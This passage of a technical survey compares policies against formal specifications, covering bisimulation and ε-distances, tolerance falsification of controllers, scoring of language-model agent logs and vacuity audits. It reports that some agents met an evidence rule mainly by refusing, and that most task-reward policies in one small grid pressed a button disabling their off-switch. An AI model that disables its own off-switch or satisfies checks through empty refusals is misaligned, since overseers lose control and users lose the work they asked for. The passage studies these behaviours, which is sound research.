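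A satisfaction probability of 1 does not always mean that every run is good. *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (2011) counts a system as correct if it misbehaves with probability 0. For a safety rule and a finite Markov chain, this rules out every violation, because a violation takes finitely many steps and so has a positive probability. Under a liveness rule, a violating run may still be possible. For example, a policy that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to brake will brake infinitely often with probability 1, although a run that never brakes is possible.

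### A distance that keeps the probabilities

The probabilistic bisimilarity distance compares two Markov chains without deleting their probabilities. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, call it the most widely studied distance of its kind. If states s and t have different labels, the distance δ(s, t) is 1. Otherwise it is

δ(s, t) = min over couplings ω of Σ ω(u, v) · δ(u, v)

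where the sum runs over all pairs of states (u, v). A coupling is a joint probability distribution for the next pair of states. It can correlate the two moves in any way, as long as each chain, taken alone, keeps its own probabilities. The definition is recursive, like that of the refinement distance, and again the least solution is the right one.

We can picture two tokens, one on each chain, that move at the same time. The distance is the smallest probability, over all couplings of their moves, that the tokens ever show different labels.

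For example, suppose the ideal policy repeats b, b, a. With probability 0.9, P2 takes its good branch and its labels always match those of the ideal policy. With probability 0.1, P2 emits a third b where the ideal policy brakes. The distance between the two policies is therefore 0.1. This distance limits how much their probabilities of satisfying a property can differ, for a broad class of properties that includes safety and liveness rules. The ideal policy satisfies S1 with probability 1, so P2 must satisfy it with probability at least 0.9, and P2's actual probability is exactly 0.9.

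The other three policies are at distance 1 from the ideal policy because each is certain to differ from it by the third step. P3 therefore gets the worst possible score, although it never breaks S1. The distance is symmetric and measures resemblance to one chosen policy, so it penalises legal behaviour that the chosen policy does not use.

### Jumps under tiny changes

The distance can also jump when a probability changes very slightly. Suppose a variant of P3 has a probability ε of spending a step at full speed each time it would otherwise brake, and always brakes straight afterwards. It never emits two b's in a row, so it satisfies S1 with probability 1. Its distance δ from P3 satisfies

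δ = ε · 1 + (1 − ε) · δ

If ε is greater than 0, the only solution is δ = 1. If ε is 0, every number is a solution, and the least is 0. The distance therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as ε is positive, even if the variant accelerates only once in a billion steps on average. The calculation is correct, because the variant is certain to accelerate eventually and P3 never does.

Fatmi and colleagues give a similar example with two coins tossed forever. The distance between them is 0 if both are fair, but 1 if one has even a slight bias. A running total that adds 1 for each tails and subtracts 1 for each heads shows why. With a fair coin, the total keeps swinging between ever larger positive and negative values, while with a coin biased towards tails it eventually grows without limit.

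These jumps matter because engineers usually estimate probabilities from data. If the variant of P3 never accelerates in the recorded runs, the estimates of ε and the distance are both 0, although the true distance is 1. Fatmi and colleagues prove that a small enough change in the probabilities can make the distance jump up but not down, so the danger is that two systems look closer than they are.

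### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Not every pair of systems has this problem. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands on tails and does the same with a coin that lands on tails with probability 1/2 + ε. The best coupling lets both coins land on tails together with probability 1/2 and both land on heads with probability 1/2 − ε. They differ with probability ε. The distance therefore satisfies δ = ε + (1/2 − ε) · δ, which gives

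δ = ε / (1/2 + ε)

For ε = 1/8 the distance is 1/5, and it shrinks smoothly to 0 as ε goes to 0. Unlike in the earlier examples, both processes end in the same final state, so a small discrepancy has little time to accumulate.

Building on this observation, Fatmi and colleagues call two states robustly bisimilar if some coupling brings the two tokens to the same state with probability 1. Their 2025 paper proves that the distance between such states is continuous, meaning that small enough changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in the distance. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two states at distance 0 are not robustly bisimilar, the distance between them is not continuous. It also covers states at nonzero distance, with an example in which a distance of 0.05 jumps to 1. A polynomial-time algorithm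 decides whether the distance between any two states is continuous, and in experiments it added little to the computation needed for the distance itself.

This test is most useful for deciding which states of a single model a program can safely merge, and less useful for ranking policies that run forever. If each policy has its own chain, the two tokens can never reach the same state, so even two identical copies of P3 are not robustly bisimilar. This result is a justified warning, since adding an arbitrarily small chance of accelerating to one copy would raise the distance to 1, but every pair of such policies gets the same result.

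An alternative is the ε-distance, which allows a small discrepancy at each step. A relation R between states is an ε-simulation if, whenever it relates s to t, every action a and every set X of states satisfy

τₐ(s)(X) ≤ τₐ(t)(R(X)) + ε

Here τₐ(s)(X) is the probability that action a leads from s into X, and R(X) is the set of states to which R relates some member of X. If R is also symmetric, it is an ε-bisimulation. The ε-distance between two states is the infimum of the values of ε for which some ε-bisimulation relates them. P3 and the variant that accelerates with probability ε are at ε-distance ε, so the distance does not jump when ε rises above 0.

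The ε-distance is older than robust bisimilarity but lacked a comparable recursive definition until *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting* (Desharnais, 2025). The new definition replaces the minimum over couplings with a different way of comparing probability distributions. The paper's example is a channel that loses each message with probability ε. The channel's ε-distance from a perfect channel is ε, while the bisimilarity distance is 1.

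Neither number is enough by itself. The ε-distance does not add up errors over time, so two policies that are close by this measure can behave very differently over a long run.

*Computing Distinguishing Formulae for Threshold-Based Behavioural Distances* (Forster, Schröder and colleagues, 2026) extends the ε-distance to a family that includes one-way distances, which suit specifications better than symmetric ones. It also gives an algorithm that explains why two states are more than ε apart by producing a logical formula that distinguishes them. The algorithm runs in polynomial time under mild conditions. For P2 and the ideal policy, a suitable formula would express that the vehicle brakes at step three, which has probability 1 for the ideal policy and 0.9 for P2.

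### Why reinforcement learning's metrics do not rank policies

Reinforcement learning has its own version of these distances, the bisimulation metric. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, trace it to a 2004 paper by Norman Ferns and colleagues, which put rewards in the place of labels. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, give the definition as

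d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ · W(s, s′, a) ]

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is a discount factor below 1. W(s, s′, a) is the smallest expected distance between the next states over all couplings. Two states are close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar states. The distance between two states is at least the difference between the best total discounted rewards an agent can earn from them. Researchers use this distance to merge similar states and to train networks to represent them in similar ways.

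The metric cannot rank P1 to P4 because its formula doesn't include the policy. It takes the maximum over all actions, regardless of which one a policy would choose. All four policies start from the same state of the same environment, and the distance from a state to itself is 0.

If each policy is fixed first, the result is an ordinary Markov chain with a reward in each state. Calo and colleagues show that the definition then becomes

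U(x, y) = (1 − γ) · |r(x) − r(y)| + γ · min over couplings p of Σ p(x′, y′) · U(x′, y′)

where r(x) is the reward in state x and the sum runs over the possible next pairs (x′, y′). This can compare two policies, but only by their rewards. If the reward does not depend on S1, two policies can be at distance 0 even though one breaks the rule and the other does not.

The engineer could set the reward to 1 at each S1 error and 0 elsewhere, and compare every policy with a chain whose reward is always 0. U is then the expected discounted sum of errors. With γ = 0.9, it is 0 for P3, 0.03 for P2, 0.081 for P4 and 0.236 for P1. The ranking is sensible, but only the reward reflects the specification, and a program could compute the same sum without a bisimulation metric.

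These metrics are more useful for judging whether a simulator resembles the real environment. Tao and colleagues extend the definition to two different environments and bound how much reward a policy loses when moved from one to the other. If each real state is within d of its counterpart in the simulator, and corresponding actions are matched as closely as possible, a policy optimal in the simulator loses at most 2d/(1 − γ) in discounted reward, or 20d when γ = 0.9. The bound does not limit how often the policy breaks S1 unless the reward counts those errors.

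## Evidence from trained controllers and language-model agents

No published study appears to have computed a simulation distance between a trained policy and a formal specification. Researchers have applied related distances to trained systems, but to measure the quality of a model or the consistency of an agent rather than a policy's compliance with a specification. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) uses a bisimulation distance when distilling a trained policy into a smaller model that a verification tool can handle. *S^3* (2026) defines two simulation metrics, one in each direction, between a physical system and a finite model of it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) explains that an engineer who knows how far a model is from the real system can adjust the specification to allow for the gap, then check the model. *Recursive Semantic Divergence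 for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) uses bisimulation metrics to measure the consistency of language-model agents.

The nearest evidence therefore comes from studies that score trained systems against formal rules by other means.

### How engineers verify learned robot policies

A simulation distance requires a finite model of the policy and its environment, and such models have become less common in robotics. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) survey the alternatives and find that methods that handle more kinds of specification are usually limited to smaller systems.

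Methods that build a finite model support the widest range of specifications, including rules that require something to keep happening. In a 2019 example from the survey, Sun and colleagues verified a simulated quadrotor that flew in two dimensions and used a laser scanner. They had to assume linear dynamics and a network made of piecewise-linear units. The number of states in a finite model grows very rapidly with the size of the system, and the assumption that the model is faithful is, in the survey's words, "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases".

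Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could reach, and checks whether that set overlaps an unsafe region. It suits rules such as "reach A and avoid B". The computed set is larger than the true one, and the excess grows with each step, so a safe policy can fail the check. Most successful demonstrations involve small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

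Certificate functions scale better but prove less. A barrier function, for example, is negative at every starting state and never rises above zero while the system runs, which proves that the system stays in a safe region. Researchers usually train a neural network as the certificate, so a second program must check that the network has the required property everywhere.

Two other methods work on large systems without proving that a policy is correct. A run-time monitor watches for errors and can stop the policy when it detects one. A falsifier searches for a run that breaks the specification, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

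Many verification tools still accept only networks of a simple type and of shallow or moderate depth. The best robot policies increasingly use transformers, the architecture behind language models, and diffusion models, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. Researchers have only begun to verify such policies, which is partly why the studies below rely on simulations, logs and very small environments.

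### The smallest change that breaks a controller

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, measure how much a controller's environment can change before the controller breaks its specification. They describe the environment by a list of parameters δ, such as the mass of a vehicle or the strength of the wind, with normal values δ₀. The tolerance of a controller is the largest set of parameter values for which every run satisfies the specification. (Rômulo Meira-Góes, who proposed describing robustness by sets of safe environments, is a co-author.)

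The specifications use signal temporal logic (STL), a language for writing rules about quantities that vary over time and scoring each run against them. If the rule is that speed must always stay below 30, a run with a top speed of 28 scores 2 and a run that reaches 33 scores −3. A negative score means the run violated the rule. If a rule joins two conditions with "and", the run's score is the lower of the scores for the two conditions.

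Computing the whole tolerance set is intractable for a neural network in a random environment. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the smallest harmful change:

minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ such that some run under δ has a negative score

This resembles the stability radius, except that the distance is between parameter settings instead of traces.

In CarRun, one of the six test systems, a car must stay between two boundaries and not go too fast. The parameters are two multipliers that control how strongly the car responds to steering and speed commands. The trained controller is safe at the normal values, but some changes to the multipliers make the car swerve across a boundary.

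The search has two layers. The upper layer proposes parameter changes, and the lower layer runs up to 100 simulations of each change, searching for the lowest STL score. The upper layer uses that score to choose its next proposals, and stops after 100 proposals. Both layers use CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps moving its samples towards the most promising region. The baseline is a single search that combines the size of the change and the STL score into one objective. It tends to miss small changes that barely break the rule, because a larger change that causes a worse violation can do better on the combined objective.

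A third version also gives the upper layer the similarity between the worst run under the changed parameters and the worst run under the normal ones. At two settings of CarRun, the distances from normal were 0.190 and 0.184 and the worst STL scores were 0.130 and 0.125, so these figures hardly distinguish the two settings. The similarities were 0.900 and 0.995. The lower similarity at the first setting means that the car's behaviour had already changed more there, so the search should continue in that direction.

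The table gives the smallest violating change that each method found in three runs.

| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balance a pole on a cart) | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| LunarLander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not supported | 0.110 | 0.138 |
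| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

These figures are upper bounds on the true margin, because each comes from a violation that the search found, and a smaller change may also cause one. The figure for CarCircle fell by half because the search improved, not because the controller changed. For the cruise control and the water tank, the similarity clue gave worse results than the plain two-layer search. The lower layer can also miss a violation in its 100 runs, and the upper layer then treats a dangerous change as safe.

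The figures are not comparable across systems either, because they depend on the range of values the researchers chose to search. The published numbers for CarRun are consistent with a steering range 30 units wide around a normal value of 20, and a speed range 0.6 wide around 0.5. With those ranges, 0.156 could mean a change of 4.7 in the steering multiplier or 0.094 in the speed multiplier. If the ranges had been twice as wide, the same changes would have scored 0.078. LunarLander's 0.020 is a fraction of different ranges for different quantities, so it does not show that the lander is eight times as fragile as the car.

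### Ranking two controllers for one system

Two controllers can be ranked fairly only if they are tested on the same system, with the same specification, parameter ranges and search effort. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same team, nearly meets these conditions. It pairs classical controllers, which engineers design from equations, with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The distances below are the smallest that either random sampling or CMA-ES found. Each percentage is the share of 300 random parameter changes for which the search found a violation.

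| System | Smallest violation, classical | Smallest violation, learned | Random changes that failed, classical | Random changes that failed, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.38 | 0.26 | 9% | 22% |
| LunarLander | 0.03 | 0.03 | 24% | 33% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.3% | 18% |
| Water tank | 0.06 | 0.30 | 36% | 30% |

The classical controller looks better for the cart and the cruise control, and the learned one for the water tank. One number may not be enough to compare controllers. For example, both of the lander's controllers can fail after a tiny change, but the learned one fails over a larger part of the range. On a fifth system, a fuel controller, neither search found a violation for either type of controller.

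Even the gap between 0.64 and 0.11 doesn't strictly prove that the classical controller has the larger margin. The learned cruise controller's margin is at most 0.11, but a proof would also have to show, using one of the verification methods above, that no change up to 0.11 breaks the classical one. The study provides only supporting evidence, since 600 sampled changes produced just six violations, all at 0.64 or more.

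Zhang and colleagues also observed that, as conditions worsen, the STL score usually declines smoothly for classical controllers but can drop suddenly for learned ones. An engineer who tests a learned controller under slightly worse conditions may therefore see no warning before it fails. The researchers caution that comparing the two types was not their main aim.

Tolerance falsification seems to have had no direct successor in 2025 or 2026, though other work covers parts of the problem. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) compare three set-ups of a learned throttle controller on one F-16 simulator. The aircraft's airspeed must stay within a set band during the final seconds of each manoeuvre. They test the set-ups under normal conditions and under one severe combination of modelling errors, slow actuators, sensor noise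 and sudden changes of target. The set-ups share a system and a specification, as required, but a fixed stress test does not measure how much disturbance each can take. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses language models to look for inputs that violate a specification, such as throttle and brake settings for a simulated automatic transmission. A better falsifier of this kind could replace the lower layer of the search in tolerance falsification.

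### Scoring the logs of language-model agents

A language-model agent that uses tools, such as a search engine or a file reader, leaves a log of its calls. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, score such logs against a procedure written as a set of weighted temporal-logic constraints. One constraint might be that every search must eventually lead to a citation. The compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the violated constraints) / (weight of all constraints)

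In their benchmark, a program first carries out each task correctly and then derives the constraints from its log. The constraints fall into six layers with hand-set weights:

| Layer | What it checks | Weight per constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent takes the right branch | 2.0 |
| 2 | Arguments given in the prompt are correct | 1.5 |
| 3 | The whole sequence of calls is in order | 4.0 |
| 4 | Particular pairs of calls are in order | 3.0 |
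| 5 | Each tool has the right number of calls | 3.0 |
| 6 | All arguments are exact, including computed ones | 1.0 |

The tasks come from twelve templates built from loops, branches and lists, at five levels of difficulty. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names such as "tool_a" that give no hint about the procedure. Elkoussy and Perez ran seven open-weight models 360 times each in three settings. In the baseline, the agent runs freely and receives a score at the end. Under block-and-warn, a program checks each call before it runs, blocks violations and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. Soft-block ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

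Block-and-warn raised average compliance for five of the seven models, with the largest gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.596 to 0.867. The other two, which already scored well, fell slightly, from 0.909 to 0.896 and from 0.874 to 0.829. The share of correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Soft-block gave the lowest compliance for three models (four according to the text), because ending a run removes the chance to recover. The ranking also depends on the setting. Gemma-4-31B is fourth in the baseline but first under block-and-warn, with 0.961.

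### What the score owes to its weights

The published pass rates for each layer let us estimate how the baseline scores would change under other weights. The middle three columns below are simple averages of these rates. They are approximate because tasks differ in how many constraints each layer contains.

| Model | Published score | All six layers equal | Without layers 3 and 4 | Layers 3 and 4 only | Correct answers |
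|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

Equal weights leave the ranking unchanged, but the ranking depends on how much weight the ordering of calls gets. Without the two ordering layers, Qwen3-Next-80B drops from second place to fifth, and four of the other models score between 0.96 and 0.99. If those layers had more than about 58% of the weight, Qwen3-Next-80B would come first. Whether ordering deserves that much weight depends on the task. Order matters a great deal when a clinic's agent must check for drug interactions before recommending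 a treatment, but very little when an agent looks up two unrelated facts.

A layer's effect on the score depends on how many constraints it contains as well as on the weight of each one. Layer 3 has the highest weight per constraint and the lowest pass rate for every model, yet layer 4 accounts for 55% to 77% of the lost points. This is possible only if layer 4 contains several times as many constraints as layer 3. One misplaced call can break the overall sequence and several pairs, so the score may deduct points for the same mistake many times.

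In other cases the penalty is too small. If the rule of S1 (never more than two b's in a row) were a single constraint, a log with three b's in a row just once would lose as many points as a log of nothing but b's. The correctness distance gives the two logs different values. It also covers everything the system could do, not only the logged runs that a compliance score covers. Because the benchmark derives its constraints from one correct log, even a harmless extra call lowers the score, whereas a simulation distance doesn't penalise any behaviour that the specification permits.

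### Training on the score

Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short tasks. The reward gave a weight of one half to compliance, one quarter to correct answers and one quarter to exp(−d), where d is the edit distance between the agent's log and the reference log. A call to the right tool with the wrong arguments adds 0.5 to d, and a wrong, missing or extra call adds 1. If the agent gives the first of two calls a wrong argument and inserts an unnecessary call between them, d is 1.5 and exp(−d) is about 0.22.

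Edit distance is closer to a simulation distance than the compliance score is, because it adds a penalty for each error. But it measures resemblance to a single run, and this version does not adjust for length, so one extra call reduces the term to 0.37 whether the task needs two calls or fifty.

| Test | Correct answers, before and after | Compliance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Two task patterns absent from training | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
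| Familiar patterns with new tool names | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

The headline gains of 38 points in accuracy and 17.5 in compliance come from the first row. With new tool names, accuracy rose by the same amount but compliance by only 12.5 points. Each of these tests has 39 tasks, so the accuracy gain is 15 more correct answers. The model appears to have learned something about following procedures in general, since memorised sequences would not help with new patterns. However, the reward also depended on correct answers and resemblance to the reference log, so these results do not show how much the compliance score contributed. The model still got no correct answers on one template, which combines nested loops with branches.

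An agent can also satisfy a constraint without doing what its designer wanted. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models to find functions and classes in 16 software repositories, and required that every name, path or number in the answer appear in a tool's output. Under an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly but never met this requirement, which suggests that it answered from memory. Under a stricter prompt, which required the models to use only retrieved evidence or refuse, it met the requirement in 3.7% of cases, but only 0.3% of cases were both compliant and correct. Most of the other compliant responses were refusals, which satisfy the rule because they contain nothing to check.

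### Satisfying a rule that never applies

Logicians say that such a rule holds vacuously. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measures how often this happens in trained policies. The main example is FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The specification is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset)

where F means "at some point" and G means "always". The last clause says that an agent that steps on the square "act" must later visit the square "reset". One eight-move path visits both squares, and another eight-move path avoids "act" altogether. Both satisfy the specification and earn the same reward, but only the first puts the last clause to use.

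To detect the difference, Bacchiani replaces "F reset" with an impossible condition, which turns the clause into "never step on act". If a successful run still satisfies the new formula, the reset requirement was never triggered in that run. A policy's vacuity is the share of its successful runs that satisfy the new formula. Bacchiani also computes the lowest vacuity that any satisfying policy could achieve, to separate the policy's own behaviour from what the environment forces on it. In FrozenLake this minimum is 0.

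The experiment trained 50 policies with each of three rewards. The first rewarded only the task. The second gave reward at the end of a run that satisfied the specification. The third, the shaped reward, also rewarded progress towards satisfying it during the run. Each policy was compared with others that did equally well on satisfaction probability and task reward, so those two measures would not have shown the differences in vacuity. Policies trained on the second reward were more vacuous by 0.237 on average, while those trained on the shaped reward were less vacuous by 0.165. For policies trained on the task reward, the difference was not clearly distinguishable from zero.

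The other environments gave different results:

- In a taxi task, every policy avoided the situation that triggers a maintenance rule, so nothing tested the rule.
- In an office task, all 300 policies satisfied the specification with probability 1. They differed in whether they collected coffee or mail first, but the type of reward did not explain the difference.
- In a task with a button that disables the agent's off-switch, 47 of 50 policies trained on the task reward pressed it. None of the policies trained on the specification did.
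- In two larger grids, only the shaped reward produced satisfying policies, in 28 of 28 and 11 of 11 attempts. The other two rewards produced none.

These environments are all small enough for exact calculation, and FrozenLake is the only one where the reward clearly changed the vacuity of otherwise equal policies. The audit shows that the problem can occur but does not measure how common it is in large systems.

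### Testing whether a clause influenced training

Weakening a clause, training again and comparing the two policies can mislead an engineer about whether the clause mattered. Bacchiani proves this for the second and third rewards above. A policy that satisfies the stronger specification with probability 1 also satisfies the weaker one with probability 1, so it earns the highest possible reward under both. If such a policy exists, the two trained policies may differ only because the learner happened to find different ones among several equally good policies.

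Simple forms of this test also often fail for more basic reasons. Bacchiani checked 173 published specifications, which contain 4,526 places where one could alter part of a formula. Only 631 of these places passed basic checks, such as whether the altered formula differs from the other altered versions.

A better test compares two goals that cannot both be met. Bacchiani trained one group of policies to visit "act" and another to avoid it, with the same task reward available to both. Each of the 100 policies learned its assigned goal, and the two groups visited clearly different squares. This shows that specifications can influence training and that a suitable experiment can detect the influence.

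### Vacuity and ranking

When several policies satisfy a specification with probability 1, Bacchiani recommends that engineers prefer the one that exercises the clause, or retrain towards it. Bacchiani also recommends adding tests that force the triggering situation to occur. S1 shows that adding tests is safer than choosing or retraining a policy this way.

The rule of S1 is equivalent to "after two b's in a row, the next label must be a". The cycle b, b, a triggers this rule repeatedly, so its vacuity is 0, while a system that emits only a's never triggers it and has vacuity 1. Yet the cycle has the smaller stability radius, so an engineer who preferred low vacuity would choose the more fragile system. Avoiding a dangerous situation is often the best way to obey a rule about it, and high vacuity shows only that the policy's response to that situation remains untested.

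One solution is to report compliance separately for non-vacuous cases, those in which a rule applied. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) does this for ships that must follow traffic rules, tracking both the proportion of encounters that are non-vacuous and compliance in those encounters. Without this separation, a policy that steers clear of other ships, and so has few relevant encounters, could score the same as one that handles many correctly.
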